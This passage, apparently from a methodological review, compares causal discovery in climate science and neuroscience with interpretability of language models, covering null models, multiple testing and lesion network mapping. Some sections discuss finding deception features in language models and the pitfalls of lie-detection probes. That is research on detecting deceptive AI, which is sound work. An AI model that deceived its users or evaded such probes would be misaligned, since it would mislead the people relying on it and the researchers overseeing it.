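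Using all the grid cells from the start is risky when data are scarce, because tests with many variables are then unreliable and an early mistake affects the later steps of the algorithm. In simulated climate data with three regions of 49 cells and 200 time steps, 85% of the links in Adag's output were real, compared with 66% for PCMCI on the full data. Both methods found nearly all the real links. But the check on the aggregates depends on the same unreliable tests, so if a test on 49 cells is too weak to detect a dependence, a bad aggregate passes. The method also assumes that the regions are causally meaningful.

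This standard is deliberately lower than that of causal abstraction. Total cholesterol is an ambiguous cause of heart disease, but Ninad and colleagues would accept using it to test whether the pair of LDL and HDL affects the heart, as long as the conclusion is about the pair and not the total.

### Learning regions and links together

The two-stage method can discard the part of a map that carries the influence before anyone has looked for links. Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding*, therefore learn the variables and the links in one step. Their method, CDSD, assumes that a few hidden variables z affect one another over time and that each grid cell i depends on only one of them, which we can call its parent p(i):

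xᵢ(t) = fᵢ(z_p(i)(t)) + noise

Training fits the variables, functions and links to make the observed maps as probable as possible, with a penalty for each link. To limit each cell to a single parent, the method uses a table of weights W with a row for each cell and a column for each hidden variable. The weights can't be negative, and any two different columns j and k must be at right angles, so Σᵢ WᵢⱼWᵢₖ = 0. Since no term in this sum is negative, every term must be zero, so no cell can have a nonzero weight in both columns.

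The assumption makes the hidden variables identifiable. Without it, one could replace z₁ and z₂ with z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, adjust the functions, and get exactly the same maps. The assumption rules out such mixtures because they would make each cell depend on two variables. Brouillard and colleagues proved that the only changes still possible are renumbering the variables and rescaling each one separately. The links between the variables are then identifiable too, as long as none acts within a single time step.

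They applied CDSD to sea-level pressure from 1948 to 2022, covering 3,900 weeks and 6,250 grid cells, with 50 hidden variables and links of up to five weeks. The cells of each variable formed one connected region, although the method does not require this. Many regions resembled those that climate scientists had drawn by hand. The model divided the tropical Pacific into linked eastern, central and western regions, so it represents El Niño as a pattern of interaction between several variables rather than as a single variable.

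That is partly because of the assumption, which fails wherever two processes affect the same place. In the dispute about the Arctic Oscillation, for example, pressure over Iceland might respond both to a mechanism around the whole pole and to one confined to the Atlantic. CDSD has to assign Iceland to one variable, so it can't settle the question. Weather can also cross an ocean in less than a week, which would violate the condition on links within a time step. Brouillard and colleagues didn't study how such violations affect the results. In simulations, they gave CDSD the correct number of hidden variables, which nobody knows for the real atmosphere. They also found that the two-stage method was slightly better in most cases where all relationships were linear, but failed when the cells depended non-linearly on the hidden variables.

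### An emulator that runs for decades

A model that predicts the next week well may still drift or diverge when it runs on its own predictions. *Causal Climate Emulation with Bayesian Filtering* (Hickman, Trajkovic and colleagues, 2025) turns CDSD into PICABU, an emulator meant to run for many years. PICABU was trained on 800 years of monthly surface temperatures from NorESM2, a physical climate model, under pre-industrial conditions. It predicts each month from the previous five. Its training also rewards well-calibrated probabilities and the right spectrum, meaning the right division of variation between large and small patterns and between slow and fast changes.

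The table shows how much the global mean temperature and the Niño 3.4 index vary in long runs. Both are in normalized units.

| Model | Standard deviation, global mean | Standard deviation, Niño 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| NorESM2 (the target) | 0.18 | 0.93 |
| PICABU | 0.28 | 1.05 |
| PICABU trained without the spectrum | 0.62 | 1.52 |
| Two-stage method | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Transformer without a causal graph | 0.46 | 0.62 |
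| PICABU without its filter | diverges | diverges |
| CDSD | diverges | diverges |

PICABU comes closest overall, and its El Niño has about the right rhythm, with a peak near three years. But its global temperature varies over 50% more than it should, and it cannot run without a filter that, at each step, draws several possible next states and favours those whose spatial spectrum resembles the known one. The causal graph is therefore not a self-sufficient model of the climate. The filter also assumes that the spectrum stays constant, which may not hold in a warmer world.

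Because each hidden variable belongs to a region, researchers can intervene on a single region's variable. Hickman and colleagues raised the value of the variable for the eastern equatorial Pacific during an unusually warm period around November 1851 in the simulated history, and changed nothing else. The predicted temperatures rose across the globe, as one would expect from a stronger El Niño. This shows how the emulator responds, but testing whether NorESM2 responds in the same way would require making the same change in NorESM2.

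PICABU inherits the single-parent assumption and its weaknesses. Hickman and colleagues consider this assumption the model's main limitation, because complicated patterns then require many hidden variables, and they suspect that this causes some of the excess noise.

### Assuming the graph in advance

Climate scientists sometimes know enough physics to draw the causal graph themselves. In *Disentangling Regional Impacts of Joint Teleconnections Using Causal Representation Learning*, Spuler, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) studied whether El Niño affects the autumn rains in East Africa directly or only by changing the Indian Ocean. Their method, DAG-VAE, assumes arrows from the Pacific to the Indian Ocean and from both oceans to the rain. It compresses each ocean's temperatures into one number and the rainfall map into two, and learns the compression together with the strengths of the links.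 Because the model learns both to reconstruct the ocean temperatures and to predict the rain, it is less likely than principal component analysis to lose an ocean pattern that matters for rain.

They first trained it on retrospective forecasts by a physical model, then held the Indian Ocean at normal and varied the Pacific. El Niño made it wetter off the coast and drier inland. This matched earlier experiments in which researchers had directly replaced the sea temperatures in nearly the same physical model. An average over the region would have missed the effect because the wet and dry halves partly cancel.

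When Spuler and colleagues continued training on reanalysis data from 1981 to 2023, this pattern disappeared. La Niña now dried the whole region, and El Niño made parts of the interior slightly wetter. The physical model may be wrong about the Pacific's direct effect, or 43 years may be too few to estimate it. The new pattern persisted when they trained on other periods, which favours the first explanation, but the correlation between predicted and actual rainfall in years outside the training data was only 0.27.

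The variables are identifiable only if the assumed graph is right and the oceans influence the rain strongly enough. A wrong graph is hard to detect from the data. If every pair of variables is joined by an arrow and the links are linear, a graph with the arrow between the Pacific and Indian Oceans reversed would fit the data equally well. Reversing it would change the Pacific's estimated total effect on the rain, but not its estimated direct effect with the Indian Ocean held fixed. A hidden variable that influences both the Pacific and the rain would distort the estimate of the direct effect as well.

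### Connections between brain regions

Neuroscientists who record several brain regions face the same problem, and many have used Granger causality, which the economist Clive Granger introduced in 1969. In this approach, X counts as a cause of Y if X's past improves the prediction of Y beyond what Y's own past allows. PCMCI's test is a more selective version of this idea, and both methods can wrongly infer that one variable drives another when a hidden common cause drives both variables.

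Functional MRI also makes it hard to tell which brain region drives another, because it measures blood oxygen, which follows neural activity after a delay of several seconds that varies from region to region. Suppose region A drives region B within 50 milliseconds, but the blood responds a second sooner in B. The signal from B then comes first, and a Granger causality analysis can wrongly indicate that B drives A.

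Dynamic causal modelling, which Karl Friston and colleagues proposed in 2003, deals with this by modelling the hidden neural activity z and the blood flow separately. For the neural part, it uses

dz/dt = (A + Σⱼ uⱼBⱼ) z + Cu

where u lists what the experimenter does, such as showing a picture. A contains the usual strengths of the connections between regions, Bⱼ describes how the experimental condition uⱼ changes them, and C describes the direct effect of the conditions on each region. A second set of equations turns z into the scanner's signal. Researchers write down several possible networks, fit each one, and compare how well they explain the data after a penalty for complexity.

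The known timing of u and the assumed equations for blood flow help make the connections identifiable. The method can fail if those equations are wrong, if a region is missing, or if the right network isn't among the candidates. Five regions have 20 possible directed connections, which can form more than a million networks. Gabriele Lohmann and colleagues objected in 2012 that comparing candidates identifies the best one but doesn't show that it is a good model.

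In 2011, Stephen Smith and colleagues published a benchmark of 28 simulated brain-scanning experiments with known connections. Partial correlation, which measures how two regions vary together after accounting for the others, detected connections well, and so did several related methods. Methods based on time lags, including Granger causality, did very poorly. Few methods could determine the direction of a connection. Smith and colleagues didn't test dynamic causal modelling, although they used its equations to generate the data.

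Their most relevant result for finding concepts in AI is that mixing some of one region's signal into another's, as happens when a researcher draws the boundaries in the wrong place, made the estimated networks extremely inaccurate. Timing and direction are not a problem in an artificial network, but badly chosen features could cause the same inaccuracy as badly chosen brain regions.

### From many neurons to two equations

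Sometimes theorists can derive the coarse model from the fine one. Mean-field models replace a large population of neurons with equations for its averages. In 2015, Ernest Montbrió, Diego Pazó and Alex Roxin did this exactly for a simple type of neuron. If r is the population's firing rate and v its average voltage, then

dr/dt = Δ/π + 2rv

dv/dt = v² + η + Jr + I − π²r²

Here η and Δ are the centre and spread of the neurons' excitability, J is the strength of the connections, and I is the external input. The equations are exact for an infinite population in which every neuron is connected equally to every other and the excitabilities follow a particular bell-shaped distribution.

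The firing rate, the obvious macro-variable, isn't enough by itself because, according to the first equation, the same rate can be rising or falling depending on the voltage. Someone who recorded only r would have to look at its past values to tell whether it was rising or falling.

Such derivations work because the neurons are interchangeable, or differ only in ways that the theory averages over. Training gives each unit of a language model its own weights, so there is no obvious population to average over. Researchers therefore have to learn the coarse model from data, and they usually can't be sure they have included the equivalent of v.

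### Memory and noise

Leaving out a variable has two effects on the equations for the rest, and a small example shows both. Let x be the surface temperature of the Pacific and y the heat stored below it, both measured as departures from normal. Suppose that each month

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + 0.2 y(t) + ε(t+1)

y(t+1) = 0.5 y(t) + x(t) + δ(t+1)

where ε and δ are independent random disturbances with a variance of 1. A researcher who can't measure y can still express it through earlier values of x and δ. Putting that expression into the first equation gives

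x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + 0.2 x(t−1) + 0.1 x(t−2) + 0.05 x(t−3) + … + noise

The temperature now depends on its whole past, which is memory, and the noise contains old disturbances δ as well as the new ε. If y faded within days and not months, the memory would be short enough to ignore. In Falasca (2026), in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, the general equation for this favourable case is

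dx = f(x) dt + Σ(x) dW

The function f describes the predictable change, and Σ(x) dW is random noise whose strength may depend on the current state. The equation is justified if the discarded processes are much faster than the ones that remain. The climate has no clear gap between fast and slow processes, so whether memory of past states matters depends on which variables the researcher keeps.

### Models that fit well and respond wrongly

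Climate models can't resolve individual clouds, so they contain components that estimate the clouds' combined effect in each grid box. Researchers can train a neural network to make this estimate using a more detailed simulation. The network can be very accurate offline, when its inputs come from the detailed simulation. Once it is coupled to the climate model, its outputs change the simulated atmosphere, which then provides its next inputs.

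Noah Brenowitz and Christopher Bretherton described a failure of this kind in 2019. Their coupled simulations crashed within a few days. The network had learned to predict heating and moistening in the lower air from the state of the air above 10 km, which changes in step with rainfall. The high air predicted them well but mostly did not cause them. After they removed it from the inputs, the simulations became stable, although the average state still drifted slowly. The problem had not shown up in the offline accuracy because the high air and the rain always changed together in the original data.

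Running stably with realistic statistics is a stronger test, but it still isn't sufficient. In the example with hidden heat, suppose a researcher fits a model that predicts next month's temperature only from this month's. The best coefficient is about 0.82, and with the right amount of noise the model has the correct variance and month-to-month correlation. If an outside force then adds 1 to the temperature equation every month, the average temperature eventually rises by 10 in the true system but only by 1 / (1 − 0.82), or about 5.6, in the fitted model. A model that also used all the earlier months would give 10.5. The simple model fails because it leaves out the heat that builds up below the surface.

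Falasca argues that researchers should therefore judge a reduced model by its response to perturbation as well as by its statistics. Since nobody can try every possible force, the proposal is to start with small, brief pushes. One gives variable j a slight push in many copies of a run and measures the average change in variable k after a time t:

Rₖⱼ(t) = (average change in k at time t) / (size of the push to j)

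Adding up such responses predicts the effect of any small force over time, even in a non-linear system. The responses also show which variables affect which others, and how quickly. Falasca recommends measuring changes in the variance too, because an emulator can predict the mean correctly but not the variance.

To test the idea, Falasca trained neural emulators on very long runs of a small artificial climate. Emulators given every variable reproduced both the statistics and the responses. When some variables were hidden, success depended on which ones remained and on how the emulator represented the missing ones. More data would not have helped, since the runs were already practically endless. ACE2, a neural emulator of the atmosphere trained on a reanalysis, is a real example. Senne Van Loon and colleagues warmed the sea surface in ACE2 one region at a time and found that it didn't reproduce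 the size of the effect on the Earth's energy balance.

### Replacement models for language models

Researchers have built similar emulators of language models. In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder predicts what part of the network will compute from the activations it receives, rather than reconstructing those activations. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses only a few features at a time. Using transcoders for this computation in every layer produces a replacement model whose features influence one another directly, and researchers can trace how one feature leads to the next.

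The best replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next word or word fragment as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. The difficulty, as with clouds, is that each transcoder was trained on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model it receives activations that already contain errors from earlier layers.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add an error term at each layer, equal to the difference between the original output and the transcoder's. They also fix the attention pattern, which determines how strongly each word draws on earlier ones. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original, but this isn't evidence for the features, because these changes guarantee it. The important measure is how much of the output comes through features rather than through the error terms, which have no interpretation.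 The resulting diagrams also can't show why the model attended to certain words. In a companion study of a larger model, Jack Lindsey and colleagues said that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The errors of ordinary sparse autoencoders are partly predictable, unlike the random noise in the equation for slow climate variables. Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark found in 2024 that a linear function of the activations can predict about half of the error. The errors therefore contain structure that the features miss, which could include something like deception. The errors also change when the activations change, so a replacement model with fixed error terms describes only one run. It can respond wrongly to an intervention for the same reason as the temperature model without the stored heat. Researchers can check this with Falasca's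 test, by pushing a feature in both the original model and the replacement and comparing the responses.

### Finding a coarse model without a hypothesis

A transcoder has millions of features, so a replacement model is still far from a short description of a procedure. Tests of causal abstraction use short descriptions, but a researcher has to propose each one. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the coarse model from the activations alone.

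They assume that units influence one another only through a small number of factors. If units 1 and 2 both affect units 5, 6 and 7, for example, a single factor may carry information from the first two to the other three. Let Q record which units feed each factor and R which units each factor affects. Unit i then affects unit j exactly when some factor k has both Qᵢₖ = 1 and Rⱼₖ = 1. Training looks for the factors that best predict the activations. Saulus and colleagues proved that if the system has this structure, the model of the factors is a causal abstraction of the model of the units. In the coarse model, setting a unit changes how the factors it feeds are computed, rather than simply setting a factor.

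Several sets of factors could produce the same pattern of influence. To rule this out, Saulus and colleagues assume that each factor has anchors: at least one unit that feeds only that factor, and at least one that only that factor affects. If a unit feeds only one factor, it affects exactly the units that factor affects, so we can identify the factor's effects from the unit's. This assumption is weaker than the single-parent assumption because all the other units can belong to several factors. It fails if a network spreads a concept so widely that no unit is specific to it, which seems quite possible in a language model.

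On simulated systems that met the assumptions, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones in the cases where theory predicts a match up to rescaling. Randomly mixed factors reached about 0.6 to 0.7 in several of these tests, so 0.83 is less impressive than it sounds.

To test the method on neural networks, Saulus and colleagues trained five small ones, each with three layers of 32 units, to decide whether a number up to one million is divisible by 6. People usually check that the last digit is even and that the digits add up to a multiple of 3. The method learned three factors from the 96 activations, without any information about these two checks. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with whether the number was even. On a measure that also detects non-linear relationships, the factors scored 0.55 for divisibility by 6 and 0.32 for divisibility by 3,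 compared with at most 0.14 for irrelevant properties such as divisibility by 7.

The network clearly represents whether a number is even, but the low score for divisibility by 3 is hard to interpret. The method may have missed that step, or the networks may use a shortcut that works only for numbers up to a million. Testing whether changing a factor changes the answer as the coarse model predicts could help decide between these explanations, but Saulus and colleagues haven't done this yet. They also had to specify the number of factors, and could name them only by comparing them with concepts they already had in mind. For a language model that might be deceiving its users, nobody knows the right number of factors, and the important one could easily match no concept on the researchers' list.

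## Ruling out patterns that the method would find anywhere

Principal component analysis returns patterns for any data set, and clustering returns as many groups as the researcher requests. A sparse autoencoder fills its dictionary even if the network has learned nothing. To interpret such results, researchers need to know what the method produces when there is nothing to find. They can learn this by running the method on a null model, which is data or a system with the effect of interest removed. Chalupka and colleagues made one by pairing each Pacific wind map with a random temperature map, and the El Niño group disappeared.

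### Destroying one thing and rerunning everything

The researcher first decides what to destroy. To test whether a neuron's firing is related to a mouse's choices, one can break the timing by pairing the firing in each trial with the choice from another trial. For a probe that supposedly detects lies, one can shuffle the labels "true" and "false" among the texts. If the claim is that a network has learned something, one can replace its learned weights with random ones. Everything else stays the same. The researcher then reruns the whole analysis many times, including any step that selected features or tuned settings, and compares the scores. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this formula for the comparison:

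p = (1 + number of null runs that score at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of null runs)

If 2 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, p is 3/101, or about 0.03. With 100 random networks, p can't fall below 1/101, however well the trained one does.

Deciding which patterns to keep in the control data is often harder. Mice respond more slowly towards the end of a session. If a neuron's recorded firing also drifts because the brain tissue shifts around the probe, it will correlate with the reaction times even if the neuron has nothing to do with them. Shuffling single trials removes both drifts, so the correlation in the original data is much stronger than in the shuffled data. Pairing the neuron's recording with reaction times from a different session is safer, since those drift too.

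According to the review *Null models in network neuroscience*, null models range from liberal ones, which preserve few properties of the data, to conservative ones, which preserve many. Shuffling single trials is liberal and swapping sessions is more conservative. But a null model preserves too much if it keeps the effect being tested, because then even a real finding will fail the test.

### False hits among thousands of features

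Suppose a researcher tests 4,096 features for a correlation with deception and accepts any with p below 0.001. If none of the features is related to deception, about 4 (4,096 × 0.001) will still pass by chance. The chance of at least one false positive is 98% if the features are independent. The researcher may then read the texts that most strongly activate the features that passed and think of a plausible explanation for each.

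Craig Bennett and colleagues made this point in 2009 by putting a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. The scan divided the fish into small cubes called voxels. At a significance threshold of 0.001, 16 of 8,064 voxels appeared more active during the photographs than during rest, and several formed a cluster in the brain cavity. Chance alone would produce about eight false hits on average, and they tend to clump because neighbouring voxels share noise. No active voxels remained after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

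The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 4,096 features and an overall error rate of 5%, each feature would need a p below about 0.000012. Reaching that with the formula above would take over 80,000 null runs. An alternative that needs fewer runs is to record only the best score of any feature in each null run, and to require a real feature to beat 95% of those best scores. Twenty runs are enough for a rough test.

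Strict thresholds also miss real effects. According to *Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion‐Symptom Mapping Analyses*, liberal thresholds are legitimate for researchers who mainly want to avoid missing real effects, as long as they strictly limit their causal claims. Liberal thresholds would suit a first search for deception features, if later experiments can rule out the false positives.

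A related mistake is circular analysis, or double dipping, in which researchers use the same data to select a result and to measure it. Suppose again that none of the 4,096 features is related to lying, and that the researcher has 100 labelled texts. The best feature will still have a correlation of about 0.37 with the labels, positive or negative. On 100 new texts, its expected correlation is zero. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 42% of them.

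A null model exposes this error only if it repeats the feature selection. With shuffled labels, the best of the 4,096 features also reaches about 0.37, so the original result is unremarkable. But if the researcher selects the feature first and then shuffles the labels for that feature alone, few shuffles will give a value near 0.37, and the result will look highly significant.

### Lesion network mapping

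Correcting for the number of tests was enough to remove the false positives in the salmon scan. A dispute that began in January 2026 is about a harder case, in which the patterns are strong and replicate well but the method itself may create them.

Patients with the same symptom often have brain damage in different places. In 2015, Aaron Boes and colleagues proposed that such lesions may disrupt a common network, and developed lesion network mapping to find it. The method uses a connectome, a table of how strongly the activity of each pair of brain regions correlates, measured in about 1,000 healthy people resting in a scanner rather than in the patients themselves. For each patient, researchers use this table to map which regions correlate with the damaged one. They then average these maps over all patients, or keep the regions connected to, say, 75% of the lesions. According to The Transmitter's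 *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, more than 200 published studies and at least seven ongoing clinical trials rely on such maps, some of them to choose where to stimulate the brain.

Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, showed that the calculation reduces to

map = Σₛ mₛC

where C is the connectome and mₛ is a list that marks the damaged regions of patient s. Multiplying C by mₛ picks out the rows for those regions, so the map is a sum of rows from a table that is the same for every disorder. If the lesions are spread evenly over the brain, the sum approaches the total of all the rows. This total is high for hubs, the regions that correlate with many others.

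For example, suppose a hub correlates at 0.6 with each of six other regions, which correlate at 0.3 with one another. One disorder comes from lesions in regions A, B and C, and another from lesions in D, E and F. In the first disorder's map, the hub scores 0.6, while A, B and C each score (1 + 0.3 + 0.3)/3 = 0.53 and D, E and F each score 0.3. In the second map, the hub still scores 0.6, and the scores of the other two groups are swapped. The hub ranks first in both maps even though no patient had damage to it, and it would rank first for lesions in any three of the six regions.

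In simulations with 20 to 25 scattered lesions, a typical number for such studies, the map correlated with the row totals at more than 0.62. Van den Heuvel and colleagues found much the same in published maps, 78 of 102 of which correlated significantly with the row totals. Maps for addiction, migraine, stuttering and disorders of agency (in which, for instance, a limb may seem to move by itself) correlated with one another at 0.62 to 0.89. When they moved the agency lesions to random locations 1,000 times, the resulting maps had a median correlation of 0.84 with the original.

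These numbers are serious, but they don't show that all the maps are the same. The average correlation between the 102 maps, ignoring its sign, was 0.40, which leaves room for considerable differences. Nine basic properties of the connectome, such as its main modules, explained 93% of the variance in the maps for which lesion data were available, but two maps can depend on these properties in different proportions. For example, one map could be concentrated in the visual module and another in the motor module, and that difference would still be informative.

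When van den Heuvel and colleagues replaced the connectome with a randomized or non-biological table, the maps reflected the main patterns of that table instead. They accept that damage to hub networks may contribute to many disorders, but they don't consider the appearance of hubs in every map to be evidence for this.

### Specificity tests and better nulls

Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, two leading users of the method, replied in February that they already correct for the overlap. Siddiqi says in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Voyles Askham, 2026) that the critics left out the specificity tests that his group's conclusions depend on. These tests compare the lesions behind one symptom with lesions behind others. Both sets of maps favour the hubs, so a difference between them should reflect something else. For example, *A lesion-derived brain network of somatic symptoms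 for transdiagnostic individual application* compares 21 lesions that caused bodily symptoms with 97 that didn't, and separately with random locations. Fox concedes that his group had not published clear instructions for these analyses, so readers could easily miss how important the tests are.

Van den Heuvel and colleagues object that lesions from many disorders add up to roughly the row totals, so the specificity test only checks whether a map differs from those totals. That check seems useful, but their simulations are a stronger objection. They generated sets of lesions placed at random except for a tendency to overlap, and applied the usual combination of tests. With an average overlap of 0.16 (on a scale from 0 for none to 1 for complete), 64% of the sets produced a significant network. Passing the usual tests may therefore show only that the lesions cluster somewhere.

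In a comment in *Nature Neuroscience*, Andrew Zalesky and Robin Cash recommended stronger null models. They also regard the maps' resemblance to the connectome's modules as biologically meaningful, not just an artefact. In *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar test. They moved each lesion to a random place 10,000 times, preserving its size and shape and the overlap between lesions. A hub also scores highly for random lesions, so it has to score higher than other regions to count as significant. Preserving the overlap answers the objection about clustering.

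Three conditions passed the test, and their maps fit what was already known: visual deficits mapped to the visual cortex, amnesia to the hippocampus and parts of the cingulate cortex, and stuttering to the putamen. No region passed for migraine, for 100 lesions drawn from a mixture of conditions, or for 100 artificial lesions. The threshold was strict: a voxel passed only if none of the 10,000 random maps had a higher value there than the real map. The migraine data consisted of 11 locations, so the test may have been too weak to detect a real network.

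Van den Heuvel and colleagues had also tried random lesions as a null, and 70 of 78 maps failed even at a liberal threshold. They concluded that a better null would leave little to find, while Cui and colleagues concluded that the method works when tested against one. The two groups are partly talking about different disorders. The conditions that passed Cui and colleagues' test are neurological and have fairly well understood anatomy. They don't include addiction or depression, whose maps matter most for the dispute over treatment. František Váša, a neuroscientist who doesn't use the method, told Voyles Askham that the truth lies "somewhere in between". A map that has not been compared with randomly placed lesions is weak evidence for a disease network, but the method can probably extract some real information when the lesions contain it.

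Fox thinks the most important question is whether the maps help patients, which several trials are testing. A successful trial would justify the treatment, but it would show that the map was specific to the disorder only if stimulating another well-connected region worked less well.

### Lesions that follow the blood vessels

A strong and specific association can still identify the wrong region. Suppose damage to any part of region A causes a deficit, region B has no effect on it, and one artery supplies both. Forty patients have the deficit. Twenty have damage to the front half of A and twenty to the back half, but because of the artery's layout, all forty also have damage to B. Forty other patients have damage to neither region and no deficit. B is damaged in every patient with the deficit, while each half of A is damaged in only half of them, so an analysis that tests each location separately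 will rank B first.

Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured the size of this error with scans of 581 real strokes and invented deficits. In each of 90,469 simulations, they picked one voxel and assigned the deficit to every patient with damage there. They then ran the standard analysis, which tests each voxel separately. The centre of the resulting region was on average 15.7 mm from the chosen voxel, far enough to move a function to another lobe of the brain. The errors followed the branches of the arteries. Adding patients doesn't average them out, because the arteries have a similar layout in everyone.

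In another simulation, damage to either of two areas, one in the frontal lobe and one in the parietal lobe, usually caused the deficit. The analysis located the deficit mostly outside both areas, in the temporal lobe. An earlier study had located spatial neglect, a failure to notice things on one side, in the same part of the temporal lobe. The earlier finding could therefore be an artefact, although Mah and colleagues don't claim to know the true location of neglect.

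Shuffling the deficits among the patients would not reveal the error. Damage to B does predict the deficit, and shuffling destroys that relationship, so B would easily pass the test. The null would have to preserve how A and B are damaged together, and no shuffling of the deficits can distinguish two regions that are always damaged together in the data. Mah and colleagues had more success with a classifier that used all the voxels at once. It recovered both areas in the simulation because enough of the 581 strokes had damaged one place and not its neighbour. The researchers expect real studies to need hundreds or thousands of patients.

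Cui and colleagues' null has a similar weakness, since it moves lesions to places where strokes may rarely occur. Real lesions could then look unusually concentrated just because the arteries limit where strokes happen. The mixed lesions did not pass, which is somewhat reassuring because many of them would share this bias.

Features in a language model can have the same problem. If the texts in which a model lies are also mostly long and informal, features for length and tone will be active along with any feature for lying. Whichever of these features varies least across those texts may score highest.

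### Probes on random networks

Researchers can remove everything a neural network has learned by replacing its trained weights with random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this null to probes on BERT, an older language model. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from activations averaged over the words, and they did much better than guessing in every layer. But when the experimenters trained the same kind of probe on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, the probes on the trained model were not significantly better in any layer.

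A random layer scrambles its input without erasing it, so a review that contains "awful" still produces different activations from one that contains "superb", and a probe can learn to separate them. This probe's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that BERT represents sentiment. The result doesn't show that BERT fails to represent it, though, and the trained model's advantage did grow in the later layers. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

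Another of these experiments gave a more positive result. The probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small model Pythia 160M. The null networks kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word or word fragment before the first layer, and randomized the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. The figure was about 38% after the random layers, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better. Pythia's layers therefore add spatial information, but a comparison with guessing would have overstated how much by including what the embeddings already contained.

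### Sparse autoencoders against random baselines

In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature from texts that activated it, and an automatic score measured how well the description predicted the feature's activity on other texts. In many settings, the features of the random networks scored about as well as those of the trained ones. As with the film reviews, random layers preserve the identity of words, and a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues recommend also measuring how abstract each feature is. The trained models may well contain more interesting features, but the average score doesn't show whether they do.

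In 2026, Anton Korznikov and colleagues randomized the autoencoder instead of the network. They kept parts of it, such as the feature directions, at or near random values and trained the rest on a real model's activations. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. The restricted and fully trained versions did about equally well when their features were used to classify texts (0.69 and 0.72) or to edit the model's knowledge (0.73 and 0.72).

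Heap and colleagues' result means that a feature with a clear description need not reflect anything the network learned. Korznikov and colleagues' result supports a different conclusion, that a feature can be useful even if training did little to determine its direction, perhaps because a dictionary of many thousands of directions will contain some that are close to any given concept. Similarly, in lesion network mapping, random lesions produce plausible maps because the connectome already has so much structure. These results are a reason not to assume that a feature is one of the network's own units just because people can interpret it.

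### Matching the null to the claim

A null model is informative only if it removes the structure that the claim is about. For example, randomly rotating a layer's activations is a good test of the claim that single units represent concepts, because it replaces each unit with a mixture of units. It is useless for testing an ordinary linear probe, which can undo the rotation by changing its weights and will score about the same as before.

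| Claim | What to randomize | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron's firing is related to behaviour | The pairing of recordings with sessions | Slow drift within each session |
| Lesions behind a symptom share a network | The lesions' locations | Their size, shape and overlap |
| A network map is specific to one symptom | Symptom labels among related conditions | All the lesions |
| A feature is related to lying | The labels of the texts | The activations and the search for the best feature |
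| The network learned to represent a concept | All its weights | The architecture, texts and probe |
| The layers add something to the embeddings | The weights after the embeddings | The embeddings |
| Training the autoencoder found the feature | The feature directions | The network's activations |

A result can pass the right test and still not be causal, because the network may not use the information that a probe finds in it. Hirabayashi (2026), in *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals*, makes a similar point about the brain. A lesion does disturb the brain, but the connections in a lesion network map are correlations, so the map can't show which part of a circuit produces the symptom or whether a treatment should activate or inhibit it. Hirabayashi proposes testing the candidate circuits in animals before targeting them in patients.

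Passing such a test also doesn't establish what to call the variable. Cui and colleagues compared patients who were unaware of their own paralysis with patients who were unaware of their own loss of vision. After they removed what the two groups' maps shared, the rest of the vision-loss map lay in the visual system, and it passed a test against 10,000 shuffles of the labels. But these patients had lost vision as well as awareness of the loss, so the map may just show damage that impairs sight.

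Lie detectors have the same weakness when the false answers in their training data follow an instruction to deceive. A probe that detects the instruction will do better with the real labels than with shuffled ones, however many times researchers shuffle them, because shuffling breaks the labels' link with the instruction as well as their link with lying. Researchers can instead shuffle the labels separately among texts with the same instruction, which breaks only the link with lying. But if every text with the instruction to deceive contains a lie, this shuffle changes nothing, and they need new texts in which the model lies without the instruction or tells the truth despite it.

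## Testing a candidate by intervention

To find out whether a network uses the information a probe finds in it, researchers have to change the candidate and see what happens to the output. Observations can first narrow the list of candidates, if researchers are careful about what they conclude from them.

### What encoding and decoding models allow

Neuroscientists use two kinds of model to relate brain activity to an experimental condition C. An encoding model, P(X | C), predicts each measurement X from the condition. A decoding model, P(C | X), predicts the condition from all the measurements together, as a probe does. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, showed that the permissible conclusions depend on both the type of model and whether the condition comes before or after the brain activity. The experimenter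 can randomize a stimulus, which comes before, but not a response, which comes after.

A measurement is relevant in an encoding model if it varies with the condition. It is relevant in a decoding model if leaving it out makes the prediction worse even when all the other measurements are available.

| Model | If the measurement is relevant | If it is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding a stimulus | It is an effect of the stimulus | It is not an effect |
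| Decoding a stimulus | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Encoding a response | It may be a cause of the response | It is not a cause |
| Decoding a response | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

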